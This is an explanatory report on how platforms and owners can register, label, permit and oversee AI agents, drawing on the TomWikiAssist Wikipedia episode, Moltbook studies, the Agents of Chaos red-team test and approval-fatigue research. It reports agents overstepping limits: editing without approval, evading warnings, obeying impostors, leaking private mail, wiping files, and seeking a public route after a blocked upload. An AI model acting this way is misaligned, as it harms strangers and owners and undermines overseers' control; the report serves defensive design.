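The owner of TomWikiAssist, a Claude model running on OpenClaw, never applied for permission to run it on Wikipedia. The agent began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created articles on subjects such as Long Bets and scalable oversight. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. When they raised this with the agent, it identified itself as an AI agent and added a notice to its user page. An editor then blocked the account.

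About a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked what the agent had been for. It answered at length and volunteered what it said was its owner's full name. After another editor tried to shut it down with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, the agent wrote a formal complaint on its discussion page, accusing editors of incivility and harassment. It asked someone uninvolved to file the complaint because the block prevented it from doing so itself. Wikipedia then removed its access to that page too, and the agent continued to argue its case on a blog and on Moltbook.

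On the blog, the agent accepted the block, writing "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, 2026). It did object to the editors' questions, saying that asking whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia was "a question about agency" and had nothing to do with policy. The bot policy, though, requires every applicant to state who runs the bot and for what purpose, so the editors were asking for information that an application would have given them in advance.

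The blog posts are weak evidence that the agent had a grievance of its own, because its owner, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. Jacobs had set the agent to work because he thought Wikipedia lacked important topics, and he called the ban an overreaction. He may have been right about the gaps. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's claim that its edits cited verifiable sources, and The Wikipedian thought the Long Bets article a competent summary. But good articles would not have answered the editors' objection, because the community had reserved the right to decide who may write articles automatically.

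The episode also exposed a weakness in an approval procedure built around the speed and volume of edits. In a discussion under way since mid-February, some editors argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace and so not look like a bot. An approval procedure also only works on owners who apply or whose agents identify themselves as agents, and on 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and disguised its internet connection as a home user's.

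Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI text the next day, 20 March 2026. The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, though editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing or to help with translation. Previously, only new articles written entirely by AI were prohibited, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The guideline applies to people as well as agents, but Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, had agents partly in mind because they can "run wild 24 hours per day".

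An agent could still be useful to Wikipedia without editing it. In June 2026, Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, ruled out direct editing by agents but thought they might alert editors to niche news the editors would otherwise miss (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). An agent's owner who believes topics are missing could ask editors whether they would like a list of them.

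### What Reddit, X and Bluesky allow

The large platforms all allow automated accounts in some form, but they are much stricter about those that contact people than about those that only post. The April 2026 version of Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* explicitly mentions AI agents. X's *Developer Agreement* has a separate rule for AI-written replies, and Bluesky sets out its expectations in a guide for bot developers.

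| Platform | Posting | Approaching people |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Needs registration, approval for API access and a clearly stated purpose | Private messages only with the user's explicit consent |
| X | Automated posts allowed | Automated replies and messages only with the user's explicit consent; AI-written replies also need X's prior approval |
| Bluesky | Regular automated posts welcome | Likes, reposts and replies only if the user has tagged the bot |

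X goes furthest in defining consent. X's *Restricted use cases* tells developers to get a user's explicit consent before sending automated replies or messages, and to respect opt-outs immediately. X's examples allow an app to answer someone who mentions it to ask for help, but not to reply to everyone who uses a certain keyword. Following an account does not count as consent to a private welcome message. By that standard, a developer whose email address appears in a public code record, as Rob Pike's did, has not consented to a letter of thanks. When a case is unclear, X's *Automation rules* advise asking the user first.

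In February 2026 X also began to enforce part of this in software by restricting automated replies through its API. According to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026), the restriction covers the free, basic, pro and pay-per-use plans, but not enterprise customers or ordinary automated posts. An agent that works through a browser, as most in AI Village do, does not use the API, so it could still send an unwanted reply, though the written rule would apply to it too.

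Reddit has been moving towards registering every automated account. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would label permitted bots, remove harmful ones and ask some suspicious accounts to show that a human runs them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). In August Reddit further restricted public API access and told third-party apps to move to its own developer platform (The Next Web, 2026). Registration with Reddit does not override a subreddit's rules, so a registered, labelled agent that posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview would still break the same community rule that the Zurich accounts broke.

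Smaller hosts can be stricter, as Hachyderm is, one of the independently run servers that make up the social network Mastodon. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* lets a bot respond only to posts that tag it, and a single tag does not entitle it to answer every later reply in the thread. This rule is useful because agents can otherwise keep a conversation going indefinitely. Hachyderm also requires consent before a bot collects or uses people's data, even when the data is public. Most agents read far more posts than they answer, so an organiser may also need permission for what an agent reads there.

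### Questions to answer before the first post

An organiser should be able to answer these questions in writing, with a link or a name for each:

- Which of the platform's rules allows this account, and has the platform given any approval that the rule requires? The answer needs a date, since both X and Reddit changed what automated accounts can do during 2026.
- Which community rule allows it, or which moderator agreed to it? If the rules do not mention agents, the organiser should ask, preferably where ordinary members can see the question.
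- What exactly did they agree to? The request should name the task, the places where the agent will post and the date it will stop. Any larger change means asking again.
- How did each person the agent will address invite contact? A tag, a direct question or a sign-up counts. A published email address does not, and neither does silence.
- Would the community welcome the same post from a person? If it would be spam or off topic from a human, labelling the account will not help.
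- Does the plan depend on people not knowing that they are dealing with an agent? If so, the organiser needs independent ethics approval for that specific design, the moderators' agreement, and a way for the people involved to consent.
- Who reads the replies, and what happens when someone says no? One refusal should be enough to stop every agent the organiser runs, on every channel, from contacting that person again.

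## Registering agents, labelling them and naming who is responsible

A platform that admits agents has to decide what to ask of each one at sign-up. Operators tend to call all of this "verification", but the term covers four separate claims, and proving one does little to prove the others.

| Claim | What an operator can require | What that proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs the account | A puzzle that suits a language model | Someone or something solved the puzzle | Who chose and wrote the posts |
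| A known person answers for it | Control of an email or social media account, or proof of identity | That person accepted the agent on that day | Whether they really run it, and how many others they run |
| It uses a certain model and software | A declaration by the owner | Very little without access to the owner's machine | Whether the declaration is true or still current |
| The same agent is still behind it | A secret key, used with every request | The sender has the key | Whether someone stole the key or replaced the model |

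Experiment organisers who set up their own agents already have this information. Platform operators have to get it from the agents' owners, who may have reasons to mislead them.

### Testing whether an agent runs the account

Moltbook introduced its five-minute arithmetic test in early February 2026, according to *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026). When the site sets a problem, nobody else can see the post or comment until the agent has solved it. In their instructions, Wilson and colleagues warned their agents that ten failures would suspend the account.

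This test cannot rule out that a human is directing the agent. A person can solve the problem by hand within the five minutes, or can write a post, submit it through the API and leave the arithmetic to a model. 10a Labs mention both methods. Even a puzzle that only a model could solve would not show who chose the subject of the post, because the owner of a genuine agent can tell it what to publish.

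Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Nankai University point out in *aCAPTCHA* that several existing tests ask for calculations that a ten-line script could do without a model. They propose instead a series of linked tasks that need language understanding and memory, with a time limit too short for a person to complete them.

Two of the same researchers later tested a simpler version in *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026). They gave eight models 100 questions, each about a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. The models answered 96.5% correctly, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two scripts that matched keywords and simple patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly. Even 21% is a problem if a site allows retries, because the better script would have about a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.79¹⁰).

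A client can also use a model to pass the test and then run an ordinary script. Testing every action would make that harder, but each test used an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments developers count when charging for model use). An agent on Wilson and colleagues' schedule, with three comments in each of 400 sessions, would use about 2 million tokens a week to prove that it was an agent.

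Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from the way they browsed a shopping site. Their best classifier correctly sorted all 600 test visits into people, scripts and agents. However, the test used different shopping tasks from the training data but the same scripts and agent programs, so it does not show how well the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar agent. The classifier also would not detect an owner dictating posts to an agent.

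### How much of Moltbook people directed

The best-known estimate of human steering, in Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), is based on the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent would post at regular intervals unless a person prompted it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts at perfectly regular intervals has a CoV of 0.

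Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (CoV below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1.0) and the remaining 29.9% as unclear. Li could not classify the other 82% of all accounts because they had fewer than five posts.

I do not think these percentages can bear much weight.

An agent that checks a site on a regular schedule can still post irregularly if it can decide not to post. If it checks every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous, even if nobody ever intervened. One long interruption can also make an agent count as human-influenced. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from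 one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.02.

There was a 44-hour gap because Moltbook went offline in early February and then reset every agent's credentials. Li treats this as a natural experiment and reports that human-influenced accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. But elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that the autonomous agents resumed before the human operators. Either order would prove little, because owners had to reconnect every agent by hand, so an early return mostly indicates an attentive owner.

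Other data weaken the link between irregular timing and human control. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts still running near the end of its data collection. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. One account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than a person can type.

Li's evidence on individual cases is more useful than the overall percentages. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in one part of the data, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests coordination. Moltbook also influenced what agents wrote. Li traced the popular phrase "my human" to the platform's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

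The share of posts that humans direct is unknown, and it depends on what counts as direction. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), expected a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on a topic that a person had chosen. An operator can do more to establish who is responsible for an account than to measure this share.

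### Linking an account to an owner

Moltbook's original sign-up page, which Willison captured in a screenshot, listed three steps. The owner sent the agent a link to the site's instructions, the agent signed up and returned a claim link, and the owner posted on X to prove ownership. This process shows that someone with control of an X account claimed the agent, but it does not establish the person's legal name or whether they wrote the agent's instructions.

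The site allows one agent per X account, but a person can have several X accounts. Wilson and colleagues also mention online reports of agents creating other agents that could pass the ownership check. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that claiming an agent was optional. This helps explain why only 7.3% of registered agents had a verified owner in Exame's October count.

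The register of owners was itself a risk. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm's researchers found a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Such keys can be safe to publish if the database has rules about who may read each row, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone with the key could read and change the whole database, which held:

- 1.5 million API tokens, the secret keys that let agents post, each of which was enough to take over an account;
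- 35,000 email addresses;
- private messages from 4,060 conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys;
- claim tokens and verification codes, the very items that were supposed to tie agents to owners.

Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That average is probably misleading, because it may include the million accounts that Huamani reports Wiz researcher Gal Nagli registered through his own agent. Without them, the other owners would have about 29 each.

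Wiz reported Moltbook's open database at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners by 23:29 and the private messages by 00:13. The researchers then found that they could still edit other people's posts, and Moltbook blocked that at 00:44. It closed the last exposed tables at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. These fixes protected the data, but they did not make it possible to tell who had written the posts published while the database was open, and they added no check on whether a new account belonged to an agent.

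### Identifying the model and software

Operators have good reason to ask which model an agent uses, since some models break rules far more often than others. But they mostly have to trust the owner's answer. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, lets an agent publish an "Agent Card" listing its abilities. Xu and colleagues note that the protocol can confirm which web domain the card came from, but nobody checks the claims on it.

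Traffic gives some clues about an agent's software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents by request timing, network connections and browser behaviour. Timing reflected the agent program's design and could change with the task or website. In Xu and Li's experiment, scripts and agents that used the same browsing tools had identical network fingerprints. Such clues might expose a false declaration about software, but they are poor evidence of which model controls the agent.

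A model's developer could in principle sign a statement that its service had produced a given text. That would be stronger evidence than the owner's claim, but would not cover downloadable models that owners run themselves. For now, an operator should record the model as the owner's claim, with a date, and ask the owner to report any change of model.

### Recognising the same agent later

A password or API token shows only that the sender knows a secret. Digital signatures are safer because the secret never leaves the owner's system. The owner creates a pair of keys, registers the public one and keeps the private one. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An attacker who copied the database of public keys could not use them to pose as the agents, whereas Moltbook's exposed tokens made this possible.

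Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol for signing web requests. It builds on a signature standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already uses signatures to recognise agents, and Visa has added a layer for payments.

None of this proves that an agent sent the request, because, as Xu and colleagues stress, a person, a script and an agent can all hold the same credential. A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is unchanged, because its owner can replace the model, the memory and every instruction while keeping the key. An operator that cares about continuity should therefore require a new registration after a major change of model or purpose, much as Wikipedia requires a new request for a new task.

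Signed identities also have costs:

- **Privacy.** If an agent uses one key everywhere, websites can combine their records of what it does. For a personal assistant, that amounts to a record of its owner's life. Separate keys for separate sites reduce the problem, but then a bad reputation on one site does not follow the agent to the next.
- **Cost.** Signing is cheap, but owners have to store keys safely and replace them after a theft, and operators have to check registrations and handle disputes.
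- **Exclusion.** Someone has to decide which keys to trust. If a few large companies do so, a hobbyist with an agent on a home computer may find it harder to get in than a big developer. Recognising agents by behaviour has a similar drawback, since Xu and Li expect companies that see a lot of web traffic to have an advantage.

Decentralised identifiers need no central authority, but they prove only who holds a key. Puzzles require no registration, but they leave nobody to contact when something goes wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let unregistered agents read and post a little, and require an accountable owner before an agent can contact people.

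### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. It did give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a period that has now ended.

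The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer or run it under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. Three duties matter most for social agents:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
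- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

An organisation that builds an agent and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a platform that only hosts other people's AI content as neither, but encourage platforms to preserve the marks. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

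Under the guidelines, which are not binding, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* reports that the guidelines also name bots on social networks as an example of systems that interact with people.

The first duty applies less clearly to email. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that an interaction counts as direct only if it happens in real time or close to it, so the duty might not cover an unexpected email that someone reads hours later. It probably doesn't cover exchanges purely between agents either, like most of those on Moltbook, because it concerns interaction with people. The separate duty to mark generated text does not depend on direct interaction with people.

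California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so sell something or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law would not cover an unwanted thank-you letter, labelled or not. Organisers should check for later amendments before relying on this scope.

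### What to put on a label

A label that names only the model can lead people to complain to the wrong organisation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the email that angered Rob Pike, so a reader who saw only that name might well blame its developer, Anthropic. But Sage had set the goal, provided the email account and let the agent send messages without review. Anthropic could not have answered for those decisions or taken Pike off the agents' list of contacts.

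A useful label begins with the responsible party: "This is an AI agent run by [organisation]. To stop all contact from our agents, write to [address]." It can then state the project's purpose and the current model. The label belongs at the top of an email or, on a social platform, on the profile and in the first message to each person. A person has to read messages sent to the contact address, and those messages should not go to the agent.

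Private owners may not want their names made public, but an agent may reveal them anyway, as TomWikiAssist apparently did on Wikipedia. A platform can publish a pseudonym, keep the owner's contact details private and forward complaints to the owner. Since the register of contact details could leak, as Moltbook's did, the platform should collect only what it needs to reach the owner and store it separately from the agents' posts and credentials.

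## Setting permissions and requiring human approval

Permissions determine what an agent can do, whereas a contact address on its label lets people complain after it has done something unwelcome. The usual principle in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. This matters especially for agents because they break written rules and strangers can talk them into harmful actions, and restricting their access limits the damage in both cases.

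### What agents did with almost no restrictions

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a February 2026 test of six OpenClaw agents with very broad permissions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents ran on isolated cloud machines and had email, long-term memory and access to the chat platform Discord. They could run any command and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

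Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them. The paper describes eleven cases.

| What happened | What would have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|
| An agent disabled its own email program to protect a non-owner's secret | No write access to the email set-up |
| Agents ran commands for people who were not their owners, and one handed over 124 email records | Software that accepts commands only from the owner's account |
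| An agent passed on emails containing bank and medical details | No access to private mail for an agent that strangers can message |
| Two agents answered each other for about an hour, and one left programs running with no end date | Caps on messages and running time |
| About ten large attachments overwhelmed an email server | Caps on storage and attachment size |
| A model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | A different provider; no permission would help |
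| A researcher shamed an agent into deleting memories and promising to leave the server | Only the owner can order changes to memory (a partial remedy) |
| Someone posing as the owner had an agent wipe its files and hand over administrative access | A check on the account's fixed ID; read-only instructions |
| One agent taught another to download research papers | Nothing to prevent |
| An agent removed people from a chat server, following a document that an outsider could edit | No power to remove members |
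| An agent emailed a false accusation to all its contacts for someone posing as the owner | Approval for mass messages |

Permissions are most clearly useful for stopping an agent from obeying strangers. One agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. Unlike the agent's judgement, a block on sharing private mail would not depend on how the person phrased the request.

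The impersonation case is similar. Anyone on Discord can change their display name, but each account has a fixed ID. An agent noticed that the impostor's ID didn't match its owner's when he wrote in a channel they had already used, but not when he opened a new private one. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the software to compare IDs before every privileged command, because this wouldn't rely on the model noticing a mismatch. Neither measure would help if someone took over the owner's account.

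The study cannot show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for single examples and had given the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another would not alter email records even though it was technically able to.

### Choosing what an agent can reach

An owner can start by giving the agent no access, then add one thing at a time, beginning with a machine and accounts. These should be the agent's own, so that a mistake does not reach the owner's files or get the owner's personal account banned. Agents working for people who do not trust each other also need to be kept separate. OpenClaw recommends giving each agent its own credentials and gateway (the program that connects a model to its tools and chat channels), and ideally its own machine.

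A shared credential can easily undermine the separation between agents. AI Village's agents have separate accounts, but they all keep their projects in one GitHub organisation. Binksmith explains that this organisation has a token for publishing websites. One agent could therefore presumably break another's site.

Many services allow read-only access, to a calendar for example, and people are comfortable granting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This makes sense for public material, but an agent that can read a private mailbox and also answer strangers can pass on what it reads, so an owner has to consider reading and sending together. An agent with access to private mail should write only to its owner. If an agent talks to strangers,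 it should read only what those strangers could already see.

The owner then chooses which sites the agent can reach. Removing a single tool often achieves little. Willison noted that an agent can replace a lost email account with free webmail. AI Village's agents can install any application and use their Google accounts to sign in to other websites. Some have joined Substack, X and the merchandise service Printful. If the organisers turned off Gmail, an agent could still post on one of those sites, fill in a contact form or ask another agent to send the message.

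Agents sometimes look for substitutes when an action fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a Claude agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

A list of permitted sites closes most of these routes if it is enforced outside the agent's machine, where the agent cannot change it. But some permitted sites also carry messages. GitHub, for example, stores code but also lets users comment on strangers' projects, so an agent that needs GitHub should have a credential that can write only to its own projects.

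The owner should also make the agent's instructions, permission settings and schedule read-only, since an agent that can edit its own permissions is effectively unrestricted. The automated check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks attempts to change the agent's permission settings or turn off logging, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it. With the outsider's document, the agent's memory held only a link, and the researcher changed the text it led to. The agent refused the new instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them until it complied in every case. Dated copies of the memory would not have revealed the change, because the link stayed the same. Denying the agent the power to remove members would have limited the damage, whatever the document contained.

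### Spending caps and the Lobstar Wilde case

An agent can make very large mistakes with money, as Nik Pash, the owner of an agent called Lobstar Wilde, found in February 2026. Pash, who worked at OpenAI, tells the story under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He gave the agent an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it. He also told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers soon launched a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, more than 50 million tokens. The agent began regularly sending small amounts to people who begged for money on X.

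Then an error caused by an overly long tool name crashed the agent's session, and the software never ran the step that saves important facts to memory. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. It picked up its habit of giving tokens away from them, but did not learn that it already owned millions of tokens. When a user asked for about $320 for an uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only afterwards, assumed the entire balance came from the new purchase, and sent all of it.

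SolanaFloor valued the tokens at about $441,000. The recipient reportedly sold them within fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers at the higher price. The sale price is a better guide to the tokens' cash value, and it is still more than 100 times the intended gift. The publicity then increased trading in the token, which earned fees for the agent. Pash reports that the wallet ended the day with over $300,000, though other owners can't count on a similar recovery.

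A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment even though the agent had lost track of what it owned. Better defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because nobody hacked the agent. The cap would have had to cover every asset in the wallet, since a limit on spending the original $50,000 would not have applied to the tokens that strangers added. It would be simpler to give the agent a small wallet that the owner tops up, and to send all income to a second wallet that the agent cannot open.

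Pash preferred to give agents desires and autonomy rather than tell them what not to do. An owner who agrees can still set a cap, because a cap doesn't require telling the agent anything.

### AI Village's approval tool

Caps are less useful for contacting strangers, because even one email can be unwelcome. AI Village instead tells its agents to submit each message's recipient and content through its "request outreach approval" tool.

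Binksmith explains that the organisers ask whether a message should provide substantial value to the recipient. This test is stricter than asking whether the message is accurate and polite, and a well-written thank-you letter to a stranger would probably fail it. But the organisers still have to guess what the recipient would value. They could reduce the guesswork by requiring some evidence that the person wants such messages, such as a public request for help.

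The exemption for replies to people who wrote first saves the organisers work, and most people who write to an agent expect an answer. It should end as soon as someone asks the agent to stop, because otherwise the agent could respond to a complaint with another email. The exemption for AIs outside the Village depends on the agent recognising which accounts belong to AIs. It also leaves out the people who may read those accounts' messages or pay for their replies.

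The main weakness of the approval tool is that the agent has to choose to use it. The agent must recognise that a message counts as outreach, submit it, and hold it back if the organisers say no. Binksmith also doesn't describe any check that the agent sends the text the organisers approved.

With a technical block, the agent would not have the password for sending email. It would write a draft, and once a person had approved the text and address, a separate program would send it unchanged. Changing a word would require a new approval. The program could check whether the recipient had written to the agent first and, if so, send the reply without approval.

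*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ties each approval to the details the reviewer saw. The gate can also block actions automatically when a monitoring program finds a violation or lacks the evidence to rule one out. In a test with one agent, automatic blocking reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

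Willison argues that a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Blocking an agent from sending email would guarantee this for email, but not for the other channels the agent can reach through an open browser.

### Approval fatigue

Approval also depends on the reviewer paying attention. People who face many requests begin to wave them through, a problem known as approval fatigue.

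Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. But in a controlled experiment, a research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions by 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

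The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the fall during sessions is a good reason to keep the number of requests low.

People also approve many actions that go beyond the assigned task when an agent is doing everyday tasks, which are closer to what social agents do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a short simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 scripted actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of those seven on average, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Only seven of the 34 allowed a public post saying that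 the user was travelling, while 30 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport. They seem to have reacted more to how risky an action looked than to whether the task required it.

Another group in Yan's study could set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. An organiser who knows that an agent should never do something is therefore better off blocking it than leaving it to be approved or refused later.

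Better information helps, but it takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four different approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
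| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and reviewers who see unsafe requests only occasionally may well be less alert than those in the study.

Hossain and colleagues were concerned with actions that look harmless until someone knows what came before. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved recipient a file that it has filled with data the user said not to share. Similarly, an outreach email can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know it is the fifth to the same charity that week. The reviewer should therefore see any earlier contact with the recipient, where the agent found the address, and a source for each factual claim.

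Too many requests can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 20.6% of practitioners said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true shares could be higher.

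One remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single actions, which suggests that they give plans more thought. For outreach, a reviewer could approve ten recipients and their messages together, and the software would then restrict the agent to those recipients and messages. An "always allow" button also saves time, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it quietly widens what the user trusts. A reviewer who clicks it for one good reply may also have approved every later reply.

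An automated check can filter requests before a person sees them. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its check, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval. Hiding these explanations from human reviewers might help them too. But Anthropic found that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In those misses, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic does not recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

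### A permission table for one agent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. Social agents also need caps on how often they act, because an action that is harmless once can be a nuisance when repeated many times.

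Suppose a local history society runs an agent that discusses old photographs on a forum, with the moderators' agreement. The agent answers people who tag it and sometimes writes to archives. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Setting | How the software enforces it | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public posts on permitted sites | Free | List of permitted sites | 0 |
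| Write notes and drafts | Free | Separate folder with daily backups | 0 |
| Reply to someone who tagged it | Capped | 20 replies a day, two per person | 0 |
| Buy scans from a listed archive | Capped | Prepaid card: $5 per purchase, $20 a day | 0 |
| Start a forum thread | Needs approval | Separate program posts only the approved text | 2 |
| Email someone who has not written first | Needs approval | Separate program sends only the approved text | 6 |
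| Spend more than $5 or pay a new seller | Needs approval | A person makes the payment | 1 |
| Read the society's private mail or members' records | Impossible | No passwords on the agent's machine | 0 |
| Visit unlisted sites or open accounts there | Impossible | Network block outside the machine | 0 |
| Change its own instructions, permissions or schedule | Impossible | Read-only files | 0 |

The reviewer gets nine requests a day, eight for messages and one for a payment. At 39 seconds each, the slowest median in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing them would take about six minutes. Outreach needs longer because the reviewer has to look up the recipient and check the claims. Allowing four minutes for each message and one minute for the payment gives a more realistic total of 33 minutes.

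If the 20 replies also needed approval, at two minutes each, the total would rise to 73 minutes. Wilson and colleagues gave each of their Moltbook agents a routine of 400 sessions a week, with three comments in each. That is about 170 comments a day per agent, which would take nearly two hours a day to review at 39 seconds each.

Thirteen agents with the history society's settings would produce 117 requests a day, which would take more than seven hours to review. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, and a single reviewer would soon pass that number. The organiser would have to add reviewers or allow each agent fewer messages.

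Reviewers will make some errors even when their workload is manageable. If the history society's agent made one unsafe request a week and the reviewer approved 24% of them, the lowest rate in Hossain and colleagues' study, about 12 would get through in a year. Approved actions therefore need caps too, such as a maximum of six new recipients a day and a monthly spending limit. A request that nobody answers should expire without the agent acting on it.

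## Platform limits on posting, reach and harmful instructions

Owners set permissions and approval steps on their own machines, where a platform operator cannot check them. But every post, comment and vote passes through the operator's servers, where the operator can refuse, delay or hide it regardless of the agent's instructions.

### How much a cap reduces the damage

When agents start doing something unwelcome, the number of unwelcome actions is roughly:

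exposure = agents × actions per hour × hours until someone intervenes

Fifteen agents that each make 10 posts an hour for 4 hours make 600 posts. With a cap of 2 posts a day each, they can make only 30. A cap also makes quick detection less important, as the second row of the table shows.

| Situation | No cap | 2 posts a day per account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, stopped after 4 hours | 600 | 30 |
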